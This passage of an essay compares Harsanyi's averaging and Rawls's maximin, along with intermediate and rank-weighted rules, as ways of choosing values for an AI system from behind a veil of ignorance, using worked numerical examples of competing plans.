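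Some of these objections don't rule out using the average to choose between plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the aggregation rule inside a system from the standard we use to judge its effects, and a defender of Harsanyi could use the average only as a standard. For example, if P, Q and R are three sets of rules for an AI system, the observer could prefer R without wanting anyone to build a machine that calculates everybody's utility. Incomparability is a bigger problem, because an observer who cannot rank being Ana under Q against being Ben under R violates the axioms, and then there is no average to maximise.

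Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align different AI systems with different norms, negotiated by the people each system affects. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible, but they leave open what makes such an agreement fair. One possibility they mention is that everyone should gain relative to a fair starting position, which would again require choosing a disagreement point.

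### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark deny that Harsanyi's conclusion amounts to utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise welfare (how well people's lives go), but the numbers in Harsanyi's theorems represent preferences between lotteries. Even if lives that are better for Ben always get higher numbers, the gaps between the numbers may not match the gaps in his welfare. Suppose each person's welfare is the logarithm of the utility in the example. The observer still picks R, but P has the highest average welfare.

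Greaves reproduces an exchange from the 1970s in which Sen and Harsanyi seem to talk past each other. Sen accepted that the lottery-based numbers matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepted his axioms would still choose policies by adding up these numbers, and that refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

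Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the word "welfare" had no exact scale that his numbers could misrepresent. She compares welfare to the size of a cube. We can't say whether one cube is twice as big as another until we decide whether we mean side length, face area or volume. Similarly, people could say that a life was going better or worse, and sometimes much better, without having settled on one way to measure the difference. Harsanyi chose a measure that fits what they already said and makes it more precise. Greaves adds that a scale derived from lotteries at least reflects how much a change matters to someone, whereas a count of distinguishable states of pleasure might not.

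Sen could answer that he does have an independent idea of how large a welfare gain is, since he said that his welfare figures came from introspection. Greaves tentatively concludes that the word is indeterminate. But the dispute matters less for the choice of a plan than for what we call the rule, because someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises has to choose R, whatever the numbers measure.

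It matters more when we put numbers into the formula. If a developer asked people to score their satisfaction from 0 to 100 and averaged the answers, the theorem would not support the result unless the scores matched the utilities that people's choices between lotteries would reveal. Greaves also concedes that neither theorem shows that a unit of lottery-based utility represents the same amount of welfare for different people. Even on her reading, then, they establish only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

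### A coin toss and an outright gift

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) adapt it to the impartial observer in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*. Suppose Ana and Ben both want something they cannot divide. Having it is worth 100 to either of them, and going without is worth 0. We could give it to Ana or toss a coin. An observer with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben values giving it to Ana at 50, since she gets 100 if she is Ana and nothing if she is Ben. The toss is also worth 50, because each of them has an even chance of winning. Harsanyi's observer is therefore indifferent, but Diamond thought a fair-minded person might prefer the toss because it gives both a chance.

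Harsanyi doubted that randomising makes an allocation fairer. Even if it did, he added, it would be unnecessary, because we can think of the "great lottery" that precedes life as having already given everyone an equal chance of being each person. But that lottery is imaginary, and Ben could reasonably say that a chance he had only in a thought experiment does not make up for having no chance of the good.

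Public policy offers some support for Diamond. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that the United States uses lotteries for jury service and some immigration visas, and used one for the Vietnam draft. He takes this as a sign that society sometimes accepts equal chances with unequal results. But he also finds that democracies usually insist on treating like cases alike in the end. For example, they do not use a coin toss to set different taxes for people with the same income. These practices suggest that people value equal chances in some settings, which makes Harsanyi's complete indifference to them look too strong.

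Grant and colleagues show what happens if the observer can distinguish between the two kinds of chance. An identity lottery determines who she is and exists only in her imagination. An outcome lottery, such as the coin toss, is a risk that real people face. They keep the acceptance principle, and assume that each person obeys independence for outcome lotteries and that the observer obeys it for identity lotteries. Provided that people disagree enough about the options, the observer then values a policy x at

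V(x) = (1/n) × (φ₁(U₁(x)) + φ₂(U₂(x)) + … + φₙ(Uₙ(x)))

when every identity is equally likely. Here Uᵢ(x) is person i's expected utility under the policy, including any real lotteries, and φᵢ is an increasing function that converts it into a value for the observer.

If the observer is indifferent between identity lotteries and outcome lotteries, each φ is a straight line and we get Harsanyi's average again, after rescaling the utilities if necessary. If she prefers outcome lotteries, which put the randomness in people's real chances, each φ flattens or stays equally steep as utility rises. Suppose φ is the square root. Giving the good to Ana is then worth 5, the average of 10 and 0, while the coin toss is worth about 7.07, the square root of 50.

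The same observer would also choose differently in the main example. When φ is a square root, R scores 6.48 and P scores 6.32, but a coin toss between Q and R scores 6.54. She prefers the coin toss to R because the toss gives Ana and Ben similar prospects. Cleo gets 20 either way. If φ is a logarithm, which flattens faster, P also scores higher than R. Someone who accepts a veil with equal chances can therefore still reject the plan with the highest average.

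Separating the two kinds of chance also lets the observer respect people's different attitudes to risk. Suppose the good is now divisible, and she thinks Ana and Ben are equally well off whenever their shares are equal. Ana considers an even chance of all or nothing as good as half for certain, but Ben considers it only as good as a third for certain. By the acceptance principle, the observer would rather face this gamble as Ana. But Harsanyi's formula gives the gamble the same value for both, halfway between the values of having everything and having nothing. Harsanyi would have to deny that equal shares always leave Ana and Ben equally well off. Grant and colleagues can keep that judgment by giving each person a different φ.

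Respecting people's attitudes to risk does not always favour equal chances. If everyone hates uncertainty and the observer hardly minds it, she may want as much as possible settled by birth, so that people know their fates and she bears the risk in her imagination. Grant and colleagues recognise that such an observer would reject Diamond's coin toss. Their result shows that Harsanyi's average depends on a specific view about chance, but not which view is right.

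### Why observers might compare people differently

The acceptance principle settles how the observer compares two plans for the same person, but not whether being Ana under Q is better than being Ben under R. Mongin shows that Harsanyi must therefore also assume that all observers make comparisons between people in the same way. Without that assumption, each observer still takes an average, but with her own set of utilities for everyone.

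He illustrates how they could differ by adapting a La Fontaine fable about a banker and a shoemaker. The banker would give up his wealth for the shoemaker's carefree poverty, while the shoemaker would take on the banker's worries to have his money. Each fully understands the other's life, including what it is like to have the other's tastes, so better information would not remove the disagreement.

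Harsanyi thought that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction someone with given characteristics gets from given circumstances, and that observers who knew those laws would all assign the same utilities. He admitted that nobody has such knowledge yet, but Mongin's objection would apply even if we did. Two observers might both correctly predict that the banker's desires are better satisfied than the shoemaker's and still disagree about whose life they would rather have. Harsanyi's theorem requires them to have the same preferences, which his argument doesn't establish because it shows only that they would make the same predictions.

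Disagreement among observers would undermine the veil's main attraction. As we saw, Q has a higher average than R if a unit of utility for Ana counts for more than 1.2 units for anyone else. Observers who disagree about whether it does will choose different plans, even though none of them knows who she is. They could bargain, but then they would need a disagreement point. In 1968 the economist Prasanta Pattanaik proposed using the aggregation theorem to combine the observers' moral rankings instead. Mongin doubts that unanimity should count as much for moral judgments as it does for people's own interests, and points out that the method fails if the observers also assign different probabilities.

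Another option is to treat welfare as an objective quantity and average it directly. Observers who agreed about the facts would then agree about the average, but average utilitarianism would no longer follow from anyone's preferences, and we would need a separate argument for averaging. Grant and colleagues consider a different way to secure agreement, which is to assume that the observer's utility for each person's position equals both that person's welfare, which everyone knows, and that person's own lottery-based utility. They remark that this assumption goes well beyond Harsanyi's claim to derive utilitarianism from rationality alone.

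### What someone has to accept

For a fixed population, a person who accepts all of the following premises is committed to ranking plans by average welfare.

| Premise | Result if we drop or weaken it |
|---|---|
| The morally better plan is the one that an observer would prefer if she did not know who she was | Her preference has no moral authority |
| She obeys the expected-utility axioms for all lotteries over positions, and treats chances over identities and outcomes alike | If she may treat the two kinds of chance differently, she can average transformed utilities, as Grant and colleagues show |
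| She judges each person's position by that person's preferences | She averages her own valuations, as Vickrey's chooser does |
| She gives each of the n identities a probability of 1/n | She uses a weighted average |
| All observers compare different people's positions in the same way | Each observer has her own average |
| The resulting utilities measure welfare on a common scale | She still maximises average utility, but this may not be average welfare |

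The designers of a procedure for choosing an AI's values could impose some of these premises as rules, such as telling participants to treat every identity as equally likely and to judge Cleo's position by Cleo's preferences. But they could not create agreement by rule about how Ana's gains compare with Ben's. If they supplied the comparisons themselves, they would in effect decide between Q and R before anyone went behind the veil.

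## If there are no probabilities: Rawls's route to maximin

Rawls used neither the equal chances nor the utilities in Harsanyi's average. His parties cannot estimate how likely they are to be Ana, Ben or Cleo. They compare positions by shares of primary goods, and they choose once and for all. Rawls argued that it would then be rational for them to make the worst position as good as possible, which in the example means choosing P.

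### What Rawls changes

Harsanyi's observer knows how many people there are and gives herself the same chance of being each of them. Rawls's thick veil hides the facts that might support an estimate, such as how many people in the society are poor. Rawls objected to using any probabilities that do not rest on evidence. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) notes that he did not object to equal chances as such, since he accepted that people who insist on using probabilities in complete ignorance should make them equal.

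Rawls's parties also have a different aim from Harsanyi's observer. The observer takes on each person's preferences, which the thick veil hides from Rawls's parties. They act as trustees for people whose values they do not know, and try to get them as many primary goods as possible. These goods include liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* describes this fixed motive as the most crucial difference between the two thought experiments.

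Comparing people by primary goods avoids measuring satisfaction, but it can miss differences in need. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the example of a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. On the same income as everyone else, this person is worse off. Rawls could add health to the list, but the parties would then have to decide how much income makes up for poor health. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) thought that combining several primary goods into one index was in principle as difficult as comparing people's utilities.

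Finally, the parties cannot repeat or renegotiate their choice. They are choosing the basic institutions of the society they will live in, and these will shape every later choice they make.

To follow Rawls's reasoning, we now have to read the figures in the example as measures of how well off each person is, in primary goods or in welfare, and no longer as Harsanyi's utilities.

### Choosing without odds

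Not knowing the odds is not enough to justify maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities, and they give different answers for the three plans. The principle of insufficient reason brings back equal chances, so it picks the plan with the highest average. Maximin picks the plan with the highest minimum. Minimax regret compares what each person gets with the most that person could have got under any plan, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Hurwicz's criterion ranks plans by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes, with more weight on the best outcome the more optimistic the chooser is.

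| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (average) | 40 | 43.3 | 46.7 | R |
| Maximin (minimum) | 40 | 20 | 20 | P |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall, lower is better) | 50 | 60 | 50 | P or R |
| Hurwicz, weight of 1/4 on the best outcome | 40 | 35 | 37.5 | P |
| Hurwicz, weight of 1/2 on the best outcome | 40 | 50 | 55 | R |

Minimax regret ties P and R because the largest regret under each is 50. Ben gets 40 under P when he could have had 90, and Ana gets 30 under R when she could have had 80. Leonid Hurwicz's criterion switches from P to R when the weight on the best outcome passes 2/7. Arrow and Hurwicz found axioms for choice under ignorance that make the choice depend only on the best and worst outcomes, but the axioms do not fix how much weight each should get. Rawls therefore needed further reasons for considering only the worst outcome.

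### When maximin makes sense

Rawls did not recommend maximin for choices in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought it rational under three conditions:

- The parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
- They can live with the minimum that maximin guarantees, and care relatively little about getting more.
- The alternatives have outcomes that they could not accept.

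We cannot tell from the figures in the example whether these conditions hold. Suppose that 40 is enough for a person to practise her religion, raise a family and take part in politics, and that at 20 she would lose the freedom to do so. P secures what she most needs, while Q and R risk it for extra comforts. But if 20 is a comfortable life and 90 a wonderful one, Rawls's conditions give her no reason to insist on P. Whether a choice of values for an AI system meets these conditions depends partly on what the parties may know about it.

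In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls gave the missing probabilities only a minor role in his argument and relied mainly on the acceptable minimum and the unacceptable alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it could then be rational to choose his principles even with some knowledge of the odds.

This brings Rawls closer to Harsanyi than the dispute about probabilities suggests. If people care little about rising above 40 and dread falling to 20, their utilities should reflect that. For example, suppose levels of 20, 30, 40, 80 and 90 have utilities of 0, 35, 40, 44 and 45. The average utility is then 40 for P, 26.3 for Q and 26.7 for R, so Harsanyi's observer also chooses P. Harsanyi granted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones. The two rules lead to different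 choices when the worst position is only slightly worse under one plan than under another, but everyone else does far better under the first.

### Liberties before the minimum

Rawls's parties put equal basic liberties first. Rawls denied that a greater good shared by others can make up for some people's loss of freedom. Fair equality of opportunity comes second. The difference principle comes third, and it applies maximin only to inequalities in income, wealth, powers and positions of responsibility. Describing his view as "maximise the minimum utility" omits these priorities and wrongly implies that the parties compare utilities.

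Considering liberties before income can change which plan wins. If P gave everyone 40 but had the AI system suppress Cleo's religion, the parties would reject P before comparing incomes. If Q and R respected everyone's liberties, they would tie with a minimum of 20. Rawls favoured breaking such ties by comparing the second-worst positions, then the third-worst if necessary. Q and R tie again at 30, and R wins because its best position gets 90 and Q's gets 80.

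Arrow doubted that the priority of liberty distinguishes Rawls from utilitarians. Rawls defended it mainly by arguing that everyone would refuse to trade liberty for wealth, at least once they had a certain amount of wealth. If that is true of each person, a utilitarian who adds up their satisfactions will also put liberty first. But a rule that maximised total liberty could still take some of Cleo's liberty to give Ben more. Rawls rules this out by requiring equal liberties.

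### Harsanyi's plane crash

Harsanyi attacked maximin with a story about a New Yorker who has two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but he would have to fly there the next day. The flight could crash and kill him, which is worse than having a poor job, so under maximin he must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however strongly he prefers Chicago. Someone who always followed maximin could not cross a street or drive over a bridge.

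Harsanyi objected that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on the worst possibility, no matter how unlikely it is. Suppose we add a fourth plan, S, which gives Ana and Ben 90 each and Cleo 39. Its average is 73, but maximin still picks P, because the worst-off person gets 40 under P and only 39 under S. A party who maximised expected welfare would choose P over S only if she were more than 98 per cent sure of being Cleo. Harsanyi argued that using maximin in the original position amounts to being almost certain that one will be the worst-off person, and he saw no justification for such certainty.

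Rawls could reply that his parties assign no probabilities at all. Harsanyi denied that this is possible for a rational chooser. Suppose someone offers you either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish. If you take the first bet, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and if you take the second, as if the chance is at most even. But a person may be indifferent between these bets and still prefer a bet on a coin they know to be fair. Many people find this natural, yet no probability for the candidate explains it. Arrow called the question of whether probabilities can express all uncertainty a recurrent and unresolved controversy.

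Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is fundamentally moral. On his account, Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, and Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. This seems right about why each of them set up the veil as he did. The plane crash is still relevant, though, because Rawls also relied on maximin being a rational way for his parties to choose.

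### Does maximin apply to doctors and patients?

Harsanyi also gave moral counterexamples to the difference principle. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Harsanyi took the difference principle to require treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, but he thought common sense and utilitarianism both favour the patient who would recover. In another example, a society can either teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or give a severely disabled person training that would help only slightly.

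Rawls saw these criticisms before publication. Harsanyi's postscript quotes his reply that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He replaced the two patients with a society deciding whether its scarce medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a question that affects several hundred thousand people in any large country. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

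Rawls's definition of the least advantaged gave him a better answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant people with the smallest shares of income, wealth and powers who take a full part in economic cooperation, such as unskilled workers on the minimum income. The difference principle doesn't decide what society owes people whose disabilities prevent them from working, which Rawls left to separate principles of assistance. His definition excludes some of Harsanyi's examples, but only by leaving a hard question unanswered, because he did not specify those principles.

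It does not help with plan S, where Cleo could be an unskilled worker. Arrow raised the similar problem that under maximin, any gain to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to people who are better off, provided the loss does not leave them below the worst-off. Rawls replied that such conflicts would not arise in practice, because raising the prospects of the better-off would continuously improve those of the worst-off. Arrow thought this was clearly false. A government can easily cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. If everyone's welfare did rise and fall together, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies, so Rawls could not use this claim to defend one against the other.

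### Is it only extreme caution?

Arrow saw caring only about the worst outcome as an extreme form of risk aversion. Rawls denied that his parties have a cautious temperament. He thought even people who enjoy taking risks have reason to be careful in the original position, just as people who are not especially timid buy health and fire insurance. People who like to gamble might have no opportunity to do so if they ended up in a repressive society.

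His clearest case concerns religion and conscience. He thought that people who would risk their freedom to practise their religion for a chance at a higher income do not understand what it is to have religious convictions. Since the parties may turn out to have such convictions, they should not take that risk. This is a good argument for protecting liberty of conscience, but it does little to settle whether Ana and Ben should give up 50 units each so that Cleo can have 40 instead of 39.

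The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Rawls by pointing out that Harsanyi's examples involve everyday choices, in which we can often make up our losses later, while the parties in the original position get no second chance. But the New Yorker would get no second chance after a fatal plane crash either, and it is still reasonable for him to fly. Finality makes a bad outcome worse, which justifies accepting less risk but not ignoring how small the risk is. Rawls also has to claim that the risk is either serious or impossible to estimate.

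In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also tried to separate two questions that the plane-crash example conflates. The maximin rule for choice under uncertainty is for one person deciding how to act when the outcome is unknown, while the maximin equity criterion is for a society judging the distribution of goods. Rawls said the two were very different and that his reasons for the criterion did not depend on the rule. If he was right, the criterion could be sound even if the rule is wrong and the New Yorker should fly to Chicago.

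### The strains of commitment

One of those other reasons is what Rawls called the strains of commitment, which arise because the parties must be able to honour their agreement whatever position they end up in. They must also honour it willingly, because Rawls imagined a society in which everyone accepts the same principles, knows that the others do too, and wants to comply out of a sense of justice.

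Rawls thought this counts heavily against maximising average utility. Under R, Cleo would have to live at 20 and willingly support an arrangement that is justified by Ben getting 90. Few people could do this without resentment, and Rawls doubted that we should want them to. He added that when institutions openly sacrifice some people's prospects for the benefit of those who are already better off, they undermine the losers' self-respect.

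Rawls also held that a party could justify her choice more easily to other people, including her descendants, if she based it on maximin. Harsanyi thought the opposite. If the original position had been a historical event, everyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had voted for maximin, because that vote might have deprived them of a life-saving drug or a university education. His objection also bears on the strains of commitment. In the example, Ben gets 50 less under P than under his best plan, while Cleo gets only 20 less under R than under hers. If strain depends on how much people give up, P is harder to accept than R.

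Rawls's argument from strain must therefore depend on how badly off people are, not on how much they have given up. Ben may be disappointed with 40, but he still has his liberties and enough to live on. If Cleo lacks these at 20, it is reasonable to expect more of Ben than of her. Understood this way, the strains of commitment are a good reason to reject R, but they support a decent minimum rather than the highest possible one. If people can willingly accept 40, they can very probably accept 39, so the argument does not favour P over S.

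Harsanyi also doubted that a society could depend on its citizens' sense of justice as much as Rawls hoped. He thought whole societies become that public-spirited only briefly, such as during revolutions or very popular wars. If so, any principle would put more strain on people than Rawls allowed, including people like Ben, who would have to forgo large gains under maximin.

### Rawls's later use of maximin

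In the *Restatement*, Rawls accepted that the maximin rule cannot justify the difference principle on its own. The rule works well against unrestricted utilitarianism, which does not guarantee liberty or a decent income. It works less well against what he called restricted utility, which protects basic liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees a minimum income, and only then maximises average utility. Restricted utility need not leave anyone in an intolerable position, so one of the conditions for using maximin is not met.

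In the example, a guaranteed minimum of 35 rules out Q and R. If S is not available, P is the only plan left, and restricted utility agrees with maximin. If S is available, restricted utility picks it. With a minimum of 20, all the plans would qualify, and restricted utility would pick R if S were unavailable. The choice therefore depends heavily on where we set the minimum. Rawls objected that restricted utility has no definite standard for setting it, so the better-off would keep trying to lower it. Maximin avoids this dispute because it always requires the highest feasible minimum.

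Rawls's main reason for still preferring the difference principle was reciprocity. Above the guaranteed minimum, restricted utility lets the better-off gain at the expense of the worse-off, whereas the difference principle lets them gain only if the least advantaged gain too. Rawls conjectured that under restricted utility, the worst-off would feel neglected and withdraw from public life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites low political participation among the poorest as a sign of this. But reciprocity is more convincing as a moral ideal than as a prediction about how the worst-off will behave, since many things could explain low participation, and the difference between 39 and 40 seems unlikely to make Cleo lose faith in her society.

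### Rules between the average and the minimum

A guaranteed minimum is one compromise between the average and maximin. Another is to count everyone's gains, but to count them for more when they go to people who have less. If w is a person's welfare, we can value it at

w^(1−r) / (1−r)

and choose the plan with the highest average value. The number r, which is zero or more, sets how much extra weight goes to people at lower levels. When r is 0, the value is just the welfare, and the rule picks the highest average. When r is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, and the logarithm of w takes its place.

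Arrow described the part of this family with r above 1, and noted that the ranking approaches maximin as r grows without limit. The values in this part are negative, so we can think of them as penalties for falling short. At r = 10, the penalty for a level of 20 is about 38 times the penalty for a level of 30, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the person at 20.

The table converts the average values back into welfare. Each entry is the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the plan.

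| r | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 40 | 43.3 | 46.7 | R |
| 0.5 | 40 | 39.7 | 42.0 | R |
| 0.70 | 40 | 38.3 | 40.2 | R |
| 0.75 | 40 | 37.9 | 39.8 | P |
| 1 | 40 | 36.3 | 37.8 | P |
| 2 | 40 | 31.3 | 31.8 | P |
| 10 | 40 | 22.5 | 22.5 | P |
| No limit (maximin) | 40 | 20 | 20 | P |

The choice switches from R to P between r = 0.70 and r = 0.75. For a sense of how cautious that is, an even chance of ending up at 20 or at 80 is as good as a certain 50 at r = 0, 40 at r = 1, and 32 at r = 2. Someone who would exchange that gamble for a certain 42 is already cautious enough to prefer P to R.

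Preferring P to S takes far more caution. It requires an r above 44, where the same gamble is worth just over 20.3. Someone that cautious would turn down an even chance of 80 to avoid the risk of slipping from 20.4 to 20. This is the extreme risk aversion Arrow had in mind. People can therefore reject R because of what it does to Cleo without relying on maximin or committing themselves to rejecting S.

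### A zero point in place of a disagreement point

When r is 1, the best plan has the highest sum of logarithms, and therefore the highest product of welfare levels. For the three plans, these products are the Nash products with every fallback at 0, so the ranking is the same as in the original bargain. The zero of the welfare scale functions as a disagreement point, even though the parties are no longer bargaining.

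Moving the zero can therefore change the result. If we set zero welfare 20 units lower, everyone's level would rise by 20 under every plan. The products would become 216,000 for P, 200,000 for Q and 220,000 for R, so R would win. This shift doesn't change the average and maximin rankings, since it adds 20 to every average and every minimum, but it can change the ranking under any rule between them that uses this formula. The formula also doesn't work for people below zero, and when r is 1 or more, a plan that leaves anyone at exactly zero comes out as infinitely bad.

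The zero point is still less objectionable than a fallback. Ana can raise her fallback by getting access to another AI system, but that doesn't change which level of welfare counts as zero. The zero point also gives Ben no motive to make failure worse for Cleo. But the designers have to decide what zero means. It could be a life barely worth living, or a level at which people cannot meet their basic needs, and the choice between P and R may depend on which they pick.

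### Why the curve does not fit Harsanyi's utilities

We can apply the formula to welfare or to an index of primary goods, but applying it to Harsanyi's utilities would count caution twice. Suppose an observer considers 40 units of welfare exactly as good as an even chance of 20 or 80, as she would at r = 1. Harsanyi's method then places the utility of 40 halfway between the utilities of 20 and 80. These utilities already reflect her caution, and their plain average ranks P above R. Applying the formula to them before averaging would treat her as more cautious than she is.

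Arrow used this point against Rawls, who had written that average utilitarianism assumes indifference to risk. Arrow concluded that maximin is a limiting case of average utilitarianism, approached as people become more averse to risk, rather than a view opposed to it. Rawls would not have accepted this description, since his parties have no probabilities from which to calculate an average. But it explains why Harsanyi could accept P when the figures measure welfare and still insist on R when they are utilities. Grant and colleagues do apply a curve to people's utilities, but only because they drop Harsanyi's premise that the observer treats chances over identities like any other chances.

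### Weighting people by rank

In 2017 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed another rule for choosing behind the veil, which ranks the positions in each plan from worst to best and gives more weight to the lower ranks. Equal weights produce the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank produces maximin. If the worst, middle and best positions have weights in the ratio 3:2:1, P scores 40, Q 33.3 and R 35, so P is the best of these three, but S scores higher still, at 64.5.

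The weight on a position depends on how it compares with the other positions in the same plan, not on how far it is above zero. Adding 20 to everyone's level adds 20 to every plan's score, so moving the zero of the scale doesn't change how the plans rank. Buchak also measures utility separately from attitudes to risk, so her weights do not count caution twice. But the chooser has to give up independence, the axiom that Harsanyi's averaging depends on, because the importance of one outcome now varies with the others that might have occurred.

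The parties would still need to agree on the weights. With a ratio of 5:4:3, R scores 40.8 and beats P. Experiments can show which weights people use, but the parties want to know which they should use. To answer this, Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If ignoring every better position is more cautious than is reasonable, a trustee who might be choosing for Cleo would give the worst position extra weight, but not all the weight.

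## Deciding what the parties may know

Harsanyi's observer knows everyone's preferences, while Rawls's parties don't know even their own. Much of the disagreement between averaging and maximin comes from differences like this in what the theorist lets the chooser know. Anyone who uses a veil to choose an AI's values also has to decide what the chooser may know, and an answer that suits a country's institutions may not suit an AI system.

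### Gabriel's veil for AI

Gabriel proposed the veil as one of three fair ways to choose principles for AI. The others are to look for principles that people around the world already share, and to aggregate people's views or hold a vote. Behind his veil, the parties choose principles to regulate AI without knowing who they are, their place in society, or their belief system. The veil is thick because it hides even their moral beliefs.

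The parties also lack some knowledge that nobody has. In 2020, Gabriel thought it was too soon to say what form advanced AI would take. It might be a personal assistant, a service that companies sell to consumers, or a part of public education, healthcare and welfare, with more or less autonomy. He expected the parties to choose different principles for different forms of AI, as we do for individuals, companies and states.

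Gabriel thought a few principles would appeal to the parties across a wide range of cases. They would probably want AI to be safe, with a low risk of accidents and misuse, and want to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, they might value opportunities for human control, partly for safety and partly for their own freedom, since they would still know that they had aspirations and lives to lead. Because they don't know how rich they are, they might also oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and the people who lose. This would move them towards egalitarian principles, which object to inequality, or prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to helping people who are worse off. In the strongest version, AI must bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, and does not count as aligned until it benefits the world's poorest people. In a shorter statement of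 the argument, Gabriel claimed only that the parties would want the benefits distributed widely.

These conclusions may depend more on some kinds of hidden information than on others, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

### Identity and power

Hiding a party's identity from her keeps her from using her fallback as leverage, but it also keeps her from asking for more because of what she has contributed. If Ana built the system, she can't ask to be rewarded for it, because she doesn't know that she did. This may seem unfair to her, but the parties can still choose to reward builders if the rewards lead to better systems for everyone.

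Hiding identity favours neither averaging nor maximin. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that Harsanyi's chooser does not know who she is either, and she gives no priority to the worst off. The choice between the two rules depends on how much the chooser knows about everyone else. Suppose a system has 100 hours of help to divide between Ana and Cleo. Ana gains one unit of utility per hour, while Cleo gains half a unit because of a disability.

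| Division | Ana's utility | Cleo's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hours to Ana | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal hours | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| A third to Ana, two thirds to Cleo | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A party who knows these figures and maximises her average gives everything to Ana. If she follows maximin instead, she gives Cleo two thirds of the hours. If she knew nothing about either person's needs, she would have no reason to depart from an equal split. Extra knowledge can therefore make the result harsher or kinder to Cleo, depending on the rule. *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* gives a formal version of the harsh case. Harsanyi's argument leaves open a family of rules, and the paper adds more information and an axiom of neutrality to single out one, which takes resources away from disabled people.

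### Values that concern the whole future

A party who knows her own moral or religious views can try to build them into the system. Rawls therefore hid these views from the parties and had them pursue primary goods, such as liberty and income, instead. This works best for values that concern a person's own life, because someone with enough of these goods can practise her religion, raise a family or learn the piano whatever her neighbours do.

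Many values, though, concern more than a person's own life. If Ana is a deep ecologist, she wants wild land to survive in places she will never visit. If Ben thinks it wrong to farm animals, he objects to every farm, even those that supply only other people. A country's laws already have to settle some of these disputes, but a value target for a very powerful AI system might settle them for the whole world and for a long time. Ana's income would not help her much if the system had already put the land to other uses. Kis doubted that primary goods could be neutral between people's preferences, and his doubt is more serious here because liberty and income serve a person with private ambitions much better than they serve Ana.

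The designers could add a new item to the list of primary goods, such as an equal share of influence over the future. Each person might control an equal amount of land or computing power and use it for whatever cause she likes. Ana could then protect her share of the land and buy some of Cleo's. This works reasonably well for people who want more of something, but badly for people who think something is wrong. Ben, for example, would not consider closing a third of the farms his fair share.

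Alternatively, the veil could reveal everyone's views and hide only who holds which. A party would then consider how each plan looks to an egalitarian, a libertarian and everyone else she might turn out to be. A critic writing on the economics site Econlib (2014) denies that any veil can resolve such a dispute. The egalitarian objects to inequality on moral grounds, the libertarian objects to forced equality on moral grounds, and neither is complaining about her own share.

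The objection is strong because a moral view is more than a taste. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, contrasts two disputes about holidays. Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, so they need a compromise. Emma and Fred both want a holiday, but Emma thinks they have a duty to give the money to charity and Fred thinks they don't. If there is a fact about who is right, a fair compromise might still be a mistake. A party who compares how frustrated she would be as Emma or as Fred is treating their moral disagreement as a conflict of preferences, like Carla and Dan's.

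She could instead ask which of them is more likely to be right. *Veiled Disagreement* describes a veil for this purpose, which hides only which side of the dispute each party is on. The parties are then not tempted to trust a view because it is their own, but they can still compare how reliable the two sides are. This would work well for a dispute about whether an AI system is likely to malfunction, because people have track records on such questions. If the dispute were about whether farming animals is wrong, the parties would first have to agree on who had been right about morality before.

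### Intensity in place of threats

If each party might turn out to hold any view, strong feelings can have much the same effect as threats do in a bargain. Take a plan worth 50 to 95 per cent of people and −1,000 to the other 5 per cent, and compare it with one worth 0 to everybody. To a party with an equal chance of being each person, the first plan is worth

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 47.5 − 50 = −2.5

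so she chooses the second. The minority did not need a good fallback or a threat to walk out. Their view prevailed because they mind so much.

This can be a valuable protection. If the first plan lets the majority persecute the minority, −1,000 may be accurate, and an extra 50 for everyone else should not make up for it. A bargain in which everyone's fallback was 0 would also block the plan, because it leaves the minority below their fallback. But the bargain would block even a plan that left them one unit below it, whereas taking the average would allow the plan if the minority lost less than 950 each, or if they were fewer than one person in 21.

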